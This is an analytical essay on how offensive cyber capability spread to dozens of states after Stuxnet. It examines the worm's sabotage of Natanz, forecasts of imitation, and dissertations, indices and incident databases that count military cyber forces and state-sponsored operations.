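# How offensive cyber capability spread to dozens of states, and what slowed it

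## Stuxnet and the meaning of offensive cyber capability

Offensive cyber capability is the people, tools and organization that let an actor break into others' computer systems to spy on, disrupt or destroy them. Spy agencies have hacked since at least the 1980s. The public first learned of computer code causing physical destruction in 2010, when security researchers found Stuxnet, a program planted to sabotage uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Many officials and engineers expected imitations soon, since code is easy to copy. Dozens of governments have since set up military cyber forces, but few of those forces have visibly destroyed anything.

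### What Stuxnet did

Natanz is an underground plant where Iran enriches uranium by spinning it, as a gas, in thousands of fast and fragile centrifuges. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers ran the valves and motors. The plant had no connection to the internet, so Stuxnet had to get in on a laptop or a USB stick. According to *Fully Operational*, the journalist Kim Zetter's 2025 testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Stuxnet searched each computer it infected for Siemens control software, and then for a particular model and number of controllers and other equipment. It wrote its own instructions onto the controllers if it found a match, and otherwise did no damage.

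The version that reached Natanz in late 2007 shut the exit valves on some of the centrifuges while gas kept flowing in. Pressure climbed for two hours, or until it reached five times the normal level, and then the plant ran normally for another month. Operators saw nothing odd on their screens. According to Ralph Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, an analysis that the German control-systems expert wrote three years after the discovery, the code had recorded 21 seconds of ordinary sensor readings and played them back in a loop. (Zetter describes a recording made over 30 days.)

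A version from 2009 attacked the motors instead of the valves. It raised their frequency from about 1,064 hertz toward 1,410 for fifteen minutes, waited some 27 days, and then slowed them toward 2 hertz over 50 minutes. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, calculated that the rotor wall moves at 443 meters per second at 1,410 hertz, and that the aluminum tube fails at around 440 to 450. But the code raised the frequency by only about 0.35 hertz per second, so a rotor that started at 1,064 hertz would have reached roughly 1,381 in fifteen minutes. That is below the point where it would certainly break, though perhaps fast enough to cause vibrations that would break it. Langner and Zetter both conclude that the attackers wanted the centrifuges to fail gradually so that Iranian engineers would blame bad parts.

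The 2009 version also had new ways of copying itself, and it spread beyond its target. Steve Kroft reported in *Stuxnet* (2012), for the CBS program *60 Minutes*, that a small antivirus company in Belarus isolated it in June 2010 after a client in Iran complained of a software glitch. Press coverage began that September. By November, Langner and engineers at the security company Symantec had worked out that the code was built to target centrifuges.

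Nobody has proved who wrote Stuxnet. CCDCOE's *Stuxnet (2010)*, from the case collection of a NATO-affiliated research center in Estonia, lists the suspected actor as unknown and puts the start of development at about 2005. The usual attribution, to the United States and Israel, rests largely on newspaper reports from June 2012. D'Ascanio (2015), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, reprints much of the best-known one, by David Sanger of the New York Times. Sanger's sources had taken part in a program code-named Olympic Games. They said it began under President Bush in 2006, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and a secret Israeli unit wrote the worm, and that President Obama kept the attacks going even after the code escaped. The Washington Post named the same two countries that week, as Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012)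 recorded. The two newspapers' inside sources make the case strong, but it depends on officials whom neither paper could name.

The extent of the damage Stuxnet caused is also uncertain. International inspectors recorded a peak of 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009, and by February 2010 they found 11 of the 18 groups in one section of the plant disconnected. Albright and colleagues inferred that Iran had replaced about 1,000 machines in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its already high rate of breakage would explain. Sanger's sources said that nearly 1,000 were lost in the weeks after the worm escaped in summer 2010. The earlier date is more believable because the inspectors recorded their figures at the time, but those figures do not establish the cause. Albright and colleagues also could not confirm that the plant used the type of motor drive that the code checked for. Iran's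 output of enriched uranium rose over the winter of 2009–10.

### The forecasts of rapid spread

Warnings came within months. On November 17, 2010, Michael Assante, until recently chief security officer of the body that oversees the reliability of the North American power grid, told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that Stuxnet was at its worst "a blueprint for future attackers." A briefing for members of Congress three weeks later was titled *The Stuxnet Computer Worm: Harbinger of an Emerging Warfare Capability* (Kerr, Rollins and Theohary, 2010).

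In a joint statement for a hearing on July 26, 2011, Roberta Stempfley and Sean McGurk of the Department of Homeland Security wrote that attackers could use the growing public detail about Stuxnet's code to build variants for a much wider range of industrial equipment (House of Representatives, *Cybersecurity*, 2011). The department also feared hybrids that antivirus software would miss, according to Fox Business' *Stuxnet Computer Virus Could Mutate, Pose Bigger Threat*.

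The fullest version of the reasoning came in Kroft's broadcast of March 4, 2012. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said that a bomb destroys itself along with its target, whereas a cyberweapon survives its use, so others can study it and adapt it for their own ends. McGurk, who had by then left the government, added that anyone could download the code, repackage it and use it against whoever sent it. Langner said that a decent attack on the US power grid would cost a couple of million dollars, and that a terrorist group could find people on the internet to carry it out.

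This argument leaves out the difficulty of using the code once it has been copied. Stuxnet did damage only where it found one specific arrangement of equipment, so an unaltered copy released at an American power station would infect computers but break nothing. Liam O Murchu, who led Symantec's analysis, told Kroft that someone could do the same to a power company but that it would be difficult. Using the code was still difficult in September 2026, when an unknown researcher published a reconstruction of the source code with build instructions. Tom's Hardware's *Researcher reverse-engineers infamous Stuxnet malware source code* pointed out that anyone who wants to see the full effect still needs the right Siemens software and, ideally, the hardware.

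In *To kill a centrifuge*, Langner granted that the attack fitted only one plant but argued that its tactics were generic: record normal readings, replay them to the operators, and push a machine toward its physical weak point. He expected attackers to copy those tactics, thought they could do so without a state's resources, and counted roughly 30 nations that already had offensive programs. On this view, what spreads is the method. This is a better argument than McGurk's, but it weakens the claim about speed, because attackers must still understand the next target well enough to apply the method. Stuxnet itself took considerable labor, money and testing.

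### Operations, systems and flaws

Arguments about whether the forecasts came true often depend on how terms are defined. An *effect operation* is an intrusion meant to disrupt, damage or destroy. *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, a Hear This Idea interview with an ETH Zurich researcher who studies military cyber forces, gives the example of a group linked to the Iranian government that wiped 20,000 terminals at the oil company Saudi Aramco. An *espionage operation* is an intrusion meant to secretly collect information, such as Operation Aurora, the campaign against Google and dozens of other targets that investigators attributed to China. Smeets also counts floods of traffic that knock websites offline as effect operations, although they require no break-in. Including them raises the count.

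Espionage and sabotage are hard to tell apart early on. Both begin with gaining access to a network, studying it and moving through it, often with the same tools. Researchers at first took Stuxnet for industrial espionage, probably Chinese, because it searched for Siemens software and seemed to be after factory designs. An intruder who came to steal data can also decide later to wipe it, or pass the access on to someone who will.

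*Information technology* (IT) means the computers that store and process an organization's data, such as the billing system of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. *Operational technology* (OT) means the computers that control physical equipment, such as the controllers at Natanz. Headlines about attacks on infrastructure often blur the two. Smeets said in an interview that the criminals who extorted Colonial Pipeline never reached its OT. The company shut the pipeline itself, partly because it could no longer bill anyone and partly to keep the malicious software from spreading. Sabotage through OT is harder. Langner describes three layers an attacker must get through: IT to carry the code in, the control system to manipulate the process, and the physical machine, whose weaknesses are a matter of engineering rather than software.

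An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software or hardware. Stuxnet's later version carried exploits that helped it spread from a USB stick to a Windows computer. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the maker does not yet know of, and Stuxnet used several, in both Windows and Siemens software (The Register, 2011). An *N-day* is a flaw that the maker already knows of, whether or not a patch exists. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) gives the example of Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, which cut power in parts of Ukraine in December 2016 with the help of a known flaw in Siemens protective relays. Known flaws stay useful for a long time in industrial systems. Smeets cites an average of 150 days for makers to patch them, and plant owners may take much longer to install the patch.

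Zero-days get most of the attention, but Stuxnet is weak evidence of their importance. According to Langner, the valve attack was about ten times as complex as the speed attack, yet it arrived in an infected engineering file, without the Windows zero-days that came later. Those zero-days helped the 2009 version spread, but they also made it strange enough for an antivirus company to notice.

### Four meanings of "capability"

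Huskaj (2025) writes in *A Global Policy Perspective on Offensive Cyberspace Operations* that dozens of states now possess offensive cyber capabilities. That may be right or badly wrong, depending on what counts as possessing a capability.

The loosest requirement is a *declared program*, meaning that a government has said in a strategy or budget that it is developing offensive means. Such statements are easy to count, but a government can publish one before hiring anyone, or run a program without declaring it. Sanger wrote in June 2012 that the United States had only recently acknowledged developing cyberweapons. By his account, it had by then been attacking Natanz for about four years.

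A standing *cyber force* is firmer evidence. The term here means an active-duty military organization with the authority and means to direct computer network operations, including defensive ones. In 2022, Smeets put the number of states with some publicly established cyber command at more than 40. A command may have staff and a headquarters but still be unable to act. German and Dutch commands need a mandate from parliament before they can carry out an effect operation, and some units in NATO countries have never run one. Counting forces also leaves out intelligence agencies, a serious omission because, if Sanger is right, two of them wrote Stuxnet.

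Another approach is to count states with an *observed operation*, meaning one that somebody detected, traced to a government and made public. This shows that a state acted at least once, but it misses operations that remain hidden, as those of skilled operators do for years. Stuxnet went unnoticed for about three years. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes sabotage software from 2005 that altered the results of high-precision engineering calculations and is older than any known version of Stuxnet. A sample had been in a public malware collection for nearly a decade before the company's researchers worked out its purpose.

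Observed operations can also make an actor look more skilled than it is. *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that hackers tied to Iran had widened their attacks on industrial control systems from one manufacturer's equipment to several. These systems were exposed, so an attacker could find them without first choosing a victim. A year earlier, Zetter had told Congress that Iran lacked the skill for anything like Stuxnet and did not need that skill to cause disruption.

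In the strictest sense, offensive cyber capability is the ability to cause a chosen effect at a chosen time. Smeets uses theft to explain how this differs from simply causing damage. Anyone with a hammer can smash the window of a parked car and take a handbag. Taking a handbag from a particular car, identified by its license plate, at two in the afternoon while it is moving requires planning, surveillance and probably a team. Military commanders usually want that kind of control because they mean to combine the cyber operation with something else. NotPetya, the Russian malware of 2017, did great damage with little control. It entered through Ukrainian accounting software, spread around the world, cost billions of dollars and hit Russian organizations too.

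No outsider can count the states that meet this last standard. The United States drew up a plan called Nitro Zeus to disable much of Iran's infrastructure if nuclear talks failed. It never carried the plan out, so the public cannot know whether it would have worked. Even experienced attackers sometimes fail, as Russian hackers did when they tried to take part of Ukraine's power grid offline after the full-scale invasion of 2022.

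### Many commands, few visible attacks

Smeets told Hear This Idea that from about 2010 one government after another founded a cyber command with a formal mandate for effect operations, yet relatively few countries visibly carried any out. His research began from this mismatch.

Secrecy explains some of this, though it explains quiet tampering like fast16 better than open destruction, because wiping 20,000 computers attracts the attention of their owner and the press. Zetter favors restraint as an explanation. She testified that attackers had so far held back from the most dangerous things Stuxnet made possible, and she had no doubt that they could do them. That is hard to check, because an unused ability leaves little evidence. Smeets points more to law and organization. A command that is not allowed to operate in peacetime, or even to spy, has trouble recruiting, training and keeping good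 people, so over the years it can end up without the skill to operate at all.

These explanations lead to different predictions about any tool that makes hacking easier, including AI systems. A force held back by its parliament gains little from such a tool, but a force that lacks skilled people might gain a great deal, and there may be dozens of forces in that position.

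## Counts of military cyber forces and official estimates

The fullest count of military cyber forces comes from *The Diffusion of Cyber Forces* (Blessing, 2020), a Syracuse University doctoral dissertation that tracked every UN member with an active military from 2000 to 2018. Seven states had a cyber force in 2000: the United States, Russia, China, Israel, North Korea, Greece and Thailand. By 2018, 61 of the 172 members with militaries had one, just over a third.

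### What Blessing counted

Blessing's definition of a cyber force does not require the ability to attack. A force may be authorized only to defend networks or collect intelligence from them. The count of 61 therefore does not show how many forces can carry out effect operations, and some cannot.

Blessing left out civilian intelligence agencies such as the NSA, which sit outside the military chain of command and mainly collect information. A state that kept all its hackers in a civilian agency would therefore not appear among the 61. He also left out units made up entirely of reservists, such as Estonia's volunteer Cyber Defense Unit, which can act only once a government activates them. Military incident response teams, such as Jordan's, are excluded too; they find and patch flaws in defense networks.

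Blessing drew his evidence from government publications, reports by think tanks and international bodies, academic work, news coverage and interviews with officials. If a government document named the responsible organization, he looked for two other sources to confirm it; without such a document, he wanted three sources of different types. He dated each force from its initial operating capability, when it could begin work, rather than the day a minister announced it.

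Blessing counts each state once, using the cyber unit highest in the chain of command if there are several. Denmark counts as one for 2009 to 2012, when its cyber force was a single army electronic warfare company. The United States also counts as one, although GAO, the audit agency of Congress, later gathered data on 434 defense organizations that conduct cyberspace operations.

Some of the forces also existed before these dates, with other duties. Israel's Unit 8200 has been an electronic intelligence unit since the 1950s and took on computer operations later. In the Philippines, the army's signal corps became the cyber force in 2016. A defense ministry can create such a force by giving additional duties to people it already employs.

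Sources can disagree on borderline cases. Blessing's dataset lists Albania as having a cyber force in 2018, inside its defense intelligence agency. Defence24, a Polish defense news site, reports in a survey of NATO members that Albania has no military cyber unit.

### Where the forces appeared and how states arranged them

Western Europe and North America went from 2 cyber forces in 2000 to 20 in 2018. South, Southeast and East Asia went from 3 to 14, and Eastern Europe and Central Asia from 1 to 13. Latin America had none until 2008, when Argentina, Brazil and Peru each set one up, and had 9 in 2018. That year the Middle East and North Africa had only 3 (Israel, Iran and Turkey), and sub-Saharan Africa had 2 (South Africa and Nigeria).

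States organized these forces in different ways. In 2018, 33 of the 61 belonged to a support arm such as a signals corps or military intelligence, 11 belonged to a single fighting service such as the army, and 17 drew on two or more services. In rank, 23 sat inside an existing command, 21 were new specialized bodies under a larger command, and 17 answered directly to the top of the defense establishment. By 2018, each of the nine possible combinations of parent organization and rank was in use in at least one state.

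Blessing concludes from this variety that states were adopting a general principle and had no blueprint to copy. That may help explain why the idea spread so widely. A government can decide that its military needs a cyber force without learning how another country's force works, and it can fit the new organization into its existing structure. Copying another country's force in detail would be much slower.

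### The pace before and after Stuxnet

Blessing's totals for selected years show roughly how fast states adopted cyber forces. Because each new force leaves fewer states without one, the last column of the table divides the yearly increase by the average number of states still without a force in that period.

| Period | States with a cyber force | Net increase per year | Net increase per year for every 100 states without one |
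|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 7 to 8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2005–2007 | 8 to 10 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 2007–2010 | 10 to 25 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 2010–2015 | 25 to 48 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| 2015–2018 | 48 to 61 | 4.3 | 3.7 |

The jump came between 2007 and 2010. Stuxnet did not make the news until September 2010, so nearly all of the rise must have other causes. A few of the forces counted for 2010 may have opened in the last months of the year, but their governments had probably been planning them for some time. After 2010 the number of new forces per year fell slightly, though it rose slightly as a share of the states that still had none. Neither change is large enough to suggest that Stuxnet set off a rush.

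Defense ministries are slow, but the data probably run long enough to show a delayed response to Stuxnet. A government alarmed in 2010 would have needed to win a budget, write a mandate and find staff. Because Blessing dates forces from the start of operations, the new force might not appear in the data until 2013 or later, but the data continue to 2018. Allowing for delay also makes Stuxnet a less likely cause of the forces that date from 2008 to 2010, because the decisions behind them would have come even earlier, when Stuxnet was still secret. In Estonia, the lag was about two years. Floods of traffic hit the country's websites in 2007, and its military had a unit that Blessing counts as a cyber force by 2009.

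Missing data are a bigger worry. Blessing left out initiatives in ten states, including Pakistan, Cuba, Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates, because there was too little information to code them. None of the ten has another force in the dataset. If all ten had opened forces between 2015 and 2018, the pace in those years would have been 7.7 a year, and the claim that adoption did not speed up would be wrong. That assumption is extreme, since three of the ten (Armenia, Georgia and Morocco) had only announced plans to modernize. If the ten were spread evenly over 2010 to 2018, the average for those years would rise from 4.5 to about 5.8 a year, modestly above the 5.0 of the years before.

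It is also possible that Stuxnet kept the pace up when it would otherwise have dropped. The states best placed to set up a cyber force presumably did so early, leaving poorer and smaller militaries for later. If the rate held steady even as the remaining states became less likely candidates, that could mean they were under more pressure to set one up, but this cannot be determined from the totals alone.

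The 2007 attacks on Estonia fit the timing of the spread of cyber forces better than Stuxnet does, and they clearly influenced Estonia itself, but they don't explain well where other forces appeared. Russia was still the only state with a cyber force in Eastern Europe and Central Asia in 2008, though that region had the most reason to worry. The three Latin American forces opened that same year, far from Estonia and probably too soon for the attacks to have prompted them.

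US Cyber Command was founded in 2010, too late to have started the rise, but it may have changed the kind of cyber force governments wanted. In 2010, 22 of the 25 cyber forces were inside an existing command. The other three were new commands that the United States, South Korea and Iran created that year. By 2018 the number inside existing commands had risen only to 23, while the number of higher-ranking forces had grown from 3 to 38. Governments had therefore given cyber operations a more senior place in their militaries, some by promoting units they already had. Stuxnet may also have contributed to this change. It became public in the same year that US Cyber Command opened, so the effects of the two are very hard to separate.

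### What predicts adoption

Blessing also used a survival model to estimate how a state's chance of setting up its first force at any given time depends on its characteristics. In a version that leaves gaps in the data unfilled, the coefficient on the logarithm of military personnel is 0.85 (standard error 0.14). Assuming natural logarithms, a military twice as large was about 80 percent more likely to introduce a force. The coefficient on the logarithm of spending per soldier is 0.43 (standard error 0.19), so doubling that spending was associated with a chance about 35 percent higher. Latent cyber capacity, an index of the technical base a country could draw on, has a coefficient of 1.19 (standard error 0.26), so each extra point roughly tripled the chance. Government expertise made no clear difference.

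Size and money predicted a first force well, but conflict did not. The coefficients on the number of active conflicts and on the intensity of a state's strategic environment are 0.13 and −0.05, with standard errors several times larger than the coefficients. However, the model assumes that each factor has the same effect at every stage of building a force, from the first unit to a full command, so it could miss the effect of a threat that mattered only at the beginning.

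Blessing's measure of diffusion, which represents the influence of adoption by other states, is strongly and positively associated with introducing a cyber force, though the association weakened over time. This fits a pattern in which imitation mattered most to early adopters. All of these estimates rest on few events, however, because only 54 states gained a force between 2000 and 2018, and the model divides those cases and later reorganizations among several possible routes.

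In *Capabilities and Conflict in the Cyber Domain*, a Cardiff University dissertation covering 194 states from 2000 to 2017, Craig (2020) reached a different conclusion about threats, finding that external threats and rivalries made states more likely to have cyber institutions. Craig separates *latent* capability, the skills and industry a government can draw on, from *active* capability, the institutions it builds. Measures of latent capability include medals at international programming and mathematics olympiads, computer science papers and the number of software companies. Active capability consists of a national incident response team, a military unit for network operations and a national cybersecurity strategy. Craig estimated these effects with logistic regression, which measures how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, and found that latent resources also made states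 more likely to have such institutions.

The two dissertations agree about resources. Their disagreement about threats may be due to measurement, since Craig looked at rivalry between particular states as well as conflict in general. Cause and effect are also harder to tell apart in his design. The outcome in his regressions is whether a state *has* a military cyber unit, which stays true for years after the unit is founded. Craig also found that states with more cyber capability were involved in more cyberattacks, so a rivalry could partly result from the capability it is supposed to explain.

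Craig's *Understanding the Proliferation of Cyber Capabilities*, a short essay written during the doctorate, makes a simpler comparison. It covers 95 countries that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists as victims of cyber operations. Countries created a military unit in 19 of 194 cases (9.8 percent) when they had suffered a recorded attack in the previous three years, and in 32 of 1,041 cases (3.1 percent) when they had not.

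The threefold difference is large, but the comparison has no controls. Recorded attacks and new units both became more common over the period, so they would be correlated to some extent even if neither caused the other. Rich and well-connected countries attract more spies and can also better afford a cyber force. The 1,235 cases equal 95 countries times 13 years, which suggests that countries stayed in the sample after founding a unit, when they were very unlikely to found another. Being attacked probably pushed some governments to found units, but most seem to have done so without that pressure, since 32 of the 51 new units appeared in countries with no recent attack.

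Craig's essay gives a second count of forces, with 5 in 2000 and 63 in 2017. The 2017 figure is higher than Blessing's 61 for 2018, even though Craig looked at only 95 countries. Craig counted any entity within the military whose tasks include operations on computer networks, so the count probably includes some of the response teams that Blessing excluded.

Alliance membership also seems to make states more likely to create cyber forces. By 2018, 23 of NATO's 29 members had a cyber force in Blessing's data, compared with roughly a quarter of other states. In case studies of Estonia and Germany, Blessing found that talking to allies gave both governments information about how to organize a force and made it politically easier to create one. Two cases from one alliance are weak evidence for a general rule, and NATO members tend to have the money and technical base that predict adoption anyway.

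### Official and expert estimates

Officials have tended to give lower numbers. Clapper, Lettre and Rogers (2017), in *Foreign Cyber Threats to the United States*, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that more than 30 nations were developing offensive cyber attack capabilities in late 2016. The three were then the director of national intelligence, the Pentagon's top intelligence official and the head of both the NSA and US Cyber Command, so they presumably had access to secret evidence. But their statement doesn't list the countries or explain how they were counted, and it discusses only Russia, China, Iran and North Korea individually.

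Blessing's count at the time was between 48 and 61. Forces that only defend networks probably account for much of the gap, but the two figures overlap only partly. A state can be "developing" an attack capability before it has anything that works, and it can do so in a civilian agency, which Blessing would not have counted.

Smeets's figure for 2022, more than 40 states with some publicly established cyber command, is also lower than Blessing's figure for 2018. Definitions again explain at least part of the gap. Blessing quotes an earlier paper in which Smeets counted a military cyber organization only if it had the authority and the mission to conduct offensive operations, which excludes purely defensive signals units.

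The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research published the *Cyber Index* in 2013. According to Blessing, the institute's surveys catalog national cyber-defense initiatives in general, not only military ones. He used them as a starting point for his own research, so agreement between the index and his dataset is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate searches would be.

Combining such figures to measure growth is risky. Huskaj writes that at least 40 states could mount cyberattacks by 2019, four times as many as in 2011. That implies about ten in 2011, but Blessing counted 25 cyber forces in 2010, and Langner put the number of nations with offensive programs at roughly 30 in 2013. The fourfold growth is probably due largely to a low starting figure.

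Huskaj's November 2025 survey of the subject relies on a number that was already six years old. News of a cyber command does not always add to the total. Defence24 notes that Belgium has had an independent cyber command since 2024, but Blessing had already counted a Belgian force from 2017. If states had kept founding forces at the pace of 2015 to 2018, there would be about 95 by the end of 2026. This is only an extrapolation, and the states still without a force in 2018 mostly had fewer resources to build one.

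### Declared and perceived capability

*Cyber Arms Watch*, from the Dutch think tank The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (Faesen, Klimburg and colleagues, 2022), compares what governments disclose with what outsiders believe. It gives two ratings from 0 to 5 to each of 60 states, selected because they had a cybersecurity strategy and at least four usable pieces of evidence.

The *declared* rating depends on official documents and government-approved press reports. A state reaches level 3 when a national strategy or similar document mentions existing offensive capabilities, and level 5 when it publishes details such as units, staffing and budgets. The *perceived* rating depends on outside evidence, such as indictments, sanctions, leaks and other governments' intelligence assessments. Level 1 means that outsiders believe the state has spyware, level 2 that it is working on offensive capabilities,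 and level 3 that it has launched, or could launch, some kind of effect operation. Level 5 requires several successful operations and a proven ability to destroy systems or infrastructure.

The main results table covers 58 of the states. Twenty-five of them have a perceived rating of 3 or more and 21 have a declared rating of 3 or more, but only 11 have both. Ten states, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Canada, officially say they have offensive capabilities, but outsiders rate them below 3. Only seven states have a perceived rating of 5, the highest possible: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Of these, Russia, Iran and North Korea declare nothing.

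Of the 61 states on Blessing's list that had a cyber force in 2018, Faesen and colleagues assessed 46. Of those, 19 had a perceived rating of 3 or more, meaning that outsiders credited them with being able to launch an effect operation four years after the end of Blessing's data. Six more states had a perceived rating of at least 3 but were not in Blessing's count, among them Syria, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan (which Blessing had set aside for lack of information). Having a cyber force is therefore a poor guide to whether a state can attack, and some states can do so without one that Blessing could identify.

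Each perceived rating is set by the highest-scoring source, so one generous assessment can raise a country by a level or more. Ukraine got a 0, despite official hints that it had some capability. A state whose operations foreign prosecutors tend to publicize will probably rate higher than an equally capable state whose operations stay secret or whose targets keep quiet. Canada and the Netherlands may be underrated for this reason.

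Faesen and colleagues measure transparency by subtracting one rating from the other, but this also mixes two different things. States get a higher declared rating for publishing more detail. Brazil has a declared rating of 5, the same as the United States and higher than the United Kingdom, because of how much it has published, so the ratings don't rank the skill of these countries' hackers.

### Rankings of national cyber power

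Other organizations rank states by overall strength. The best-known ranking is probably the *National Cyber Power Index 2022* (2022), from Harvard's Belfer Center. S&P Global described it as ranking 30 nations by both their capabilities and their intent to use them. Russia moved up between the 2020 and 2022 editions, which the researchers attributed to its recently demonstrated ability and resolve, including in the war in Ukraine. Including intent is reasonable when estimating danger, but it allows a state to climb the ranking by becoming more aggressive without gaining skill, so a change in rank is weak evidence that capability has spread. Faesen and colleagues excluded the index from their own scores because it did not include supporting data on individual states' offensive capability.

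OODA Loop's *Don't Rely on Tiered Rankings to Measure Cyber Power* makes the more basic criticism that a ranking suggests a contest the stronger side wins, like a battle between two navies. Hackers only need to find something badly protected, whether or not they could defeat the other side's hackers. Much weaker states therefore continue to break into American networks, even though the United States tops the rankings.

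Two careful assessments of Iran reached very different results. In 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank that sorts states into tiers, judged that Iran lacked the resources, talent and technical infrastructure for sophisticated offensive capabilities, according to a summary by the American Military University. The institute added that Iran had used simpler techniques widely and with some success. A year later Faesen and colleagues gave Iran a perceived rating of 5, level with the United States. The institute was judging the means behind Iran's operations, while the rating reflects a record of successful attacks.

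## Counts of operations traced to states

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Operations Tracker*, a public database that goes back to 2005, lists 34 states as suspected sponsors of cyber operations. That is a little over half the number of states that had a cyber force in 2018. Four of them, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, sponsored 77 percent of the operations. The tracker covers only operations that became public.

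### How an operation enters a database

A case begins when a security company, a government agency or the victim itself notices an intrusion. Investigators compare its code, servers and methods with those of earlier intrusions to work out who was behind it. If they publish the result, researchers can record the case in a database by date, target, type and suspected sponsor.

Izycki (2021) collected more than 3,000 documents for *Cyber Offensive Capabilities*, a master's thesis at the University of Brasília, and kept 1,885 that described hacking groups or their campaigns. Of these, 1,034 pointed to an attacker, if only by language or region, and 389 contained evidence of a state's support. The count of state activity therefore excludes about four in five of the 1,885 documents, though states were probably behind some of the intrusions they described.

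Naming the attacker can also take years. Most attributions come within four months of the start of an operation, but some take 50 months or longer, according to the *Attribution Tracker* from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by Heidelberg University.

The first attribution of an attack may also be wrong. When hackers attacked the French broadcaster TV5 Monde in 2015, suspicion fell on a terrorist-affiliated group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate. Months later it emerged that French intelligence suspected Russia. NoName057(16), which floods European websites with traffic, was thought to be a group of pro-Russian volunteers after it appeared in 2022. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the United States and its partners concluded that an organization set up on behalf of the Kremlin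 had created the group. Such a finding can move years of attacks from activism to state operations in the counts.

### What the databases include

The Council on Foreign Relations includes an operation in its tracker only if it suspects the attacker has ties to a state. It launched the tracker in November 2017 with almost 200 entries and 16 suspected sponsors, according to Segal's *Tracking State-Sponsored Cyber Operations*. The next update raised the number of states to 18, according to Segal and Grigsby's *New Entries in the CFR Cyber Operations Tracker*. The count of 34 states appears beside statistics for 2019, so it may be several years out of date.

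It is unclear how much of this growth is real. The Council's press release, *CFR Tracker Documents Rise in States Sponsoring Cyberattacks*, said that more countries were sponsoring operations. But Segal, who directed the project, wrote that it was hard to know whether attacks were increasing or companies and governments were identifying more of them. The same doubt applies to the number of states, since Lebanon and Ethiopia joined the list within months of the tracker's launch, too soon for either to have built a hacking program from nothing.

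EuRepoC has broader rules. Its *Methodology* requires that an incident compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system, was reported publicly, and had a political side, such as a government victim or a politically motivated attacker. Since February 2023 the project has also recorded every reported incident against critical infrastructure, whoever was behind it. Under its *Codebook* (2023), a failed attack counts only if the attackers got into the network at some point.

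EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* contains 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. The total has since passed 4,000, according to the page *European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC)* from SWP, a German research institute that helps run the project. Rottinger and colleagues counted 179 operations against EU member states in 2025, down from 211 in 2024, and 480 against the rest of the world, down from 583. The pace was still falling in the second quarter of 2026, when the project added 162 operations, 9 percent below its long-term quarterly average (EuRepoC's *Cyber Conflict Briefing*). All these figures include operations by ransomware gangs and independent activists, so none is a count of state operations.

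The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset has the narrowest rules. It contains only operations between states that are active rivals, and one entry may cover many separate attacks. Version 2.0 has 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020, up from 266 in the previous version, according to *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, a Modern War Institute article by the researchers who maintain the dataset.

Other sources show the same concentration in four states. GZERO Media (2019) attributed three-quarters of major attacks since 2006 to hackers in these countries. It counted known attacks on government agencies and technology companies, and other attacks that cost more than $1 million. In Izycki's table of 20 states with known hacking groups, the four account for 193 of 268 documents, or 72 percent. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that recent US intelligence assessments also name them as the leading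 threats, though an American list of threats would not include the United States or its allies. Because the counts draw on much the same published reports, their agreement adds less evidence than independent counts would.

### Spying, disruption and physical damage

Most known state operations are espionage. In the dyadic dataset, espionage makes up 61 percent of incidents, simple disruption 28 percent, and degradation, the most serious category, 10.7 percent. There were about 46 degradation incidents in 21 years, or roughly two a year among all the rival states covered. The researchers also rate severity from one to ten, where ten means the incident directly caused mass death. They rated 115 incidents a four, only a few a five or six, and none higher.

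The Council's figures for 2017 look similar. Of the 28 state operations revealed that year, Segal and Grigsby classed 20 as espionage, three as sabotage, two as data destruction, two as denial-of-service attacks and one as a website defacement. The Council defines sabotage as disrupting a physical process, such as the supply of electricity, so an operation can count as sabotage without breaking anything.

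The number of states falls steeply as the effects become more serious. Roughly 30 have a public record of some operation (Izycki found 29), and for most of them the published cases consist of spying. In prominent cases, at least six states have been linked to operations with effects beyond spying: Russia, Iran, North Korea, the United States and Israel (if the usual attribution of Stuxnet is right), and the United Arab Emirates, which Qatar accused of defacing a website. Only the United States, Israel and Russia are linked in those cases to interference with a physical process. Iran may be a fourth, since hackers tied to it have attacked industrial controllers in the water and energy sectors. These counts are minimums, and a complete search would probably add a few states.

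Counts also don't show changes in what attackers are trying to do. Rottinger and colleagues found that the average intensity of operations against EU states fell from 2.8 to 2.6 in 2025, but over 69 percent of the operations they traced to Russian actors involved disruption, up from 55 percent. In one of the year's most serious incidents, Russian-linked hackers opened a valve at a Norwegian dam for several hours, but the average excluded it because Norway is not in the EU. An attack on Poland's energy system that December hardly affected the average because defenders stopped it.

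### What the newcomers did

Mexico, Vietnam and Kazakhstan were notable new names when the Council launched its tracker. These states and most of those added later used hacking mainly to watch people. The update that added Ethiopia and Lebanon listed the targeting of Ethiopian dissidents and of people of interest to the Lebanese government.

Izycki's data suggest that this is typical. Nineteen of the 29 states, including China and Iran, targeted their own country more often than any other. Ethiopia hacked victims in 25 countries, but Izycki places it among states whose targets abroad were usually their own nationals or institutions. The count of 19 may be too high because Izycki matched country names in reports using software, which may sometimes have mistaken the attacker's country for the victim's. Still, domestic surveillance fits what other researchers have found about the smaller states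 on the list.

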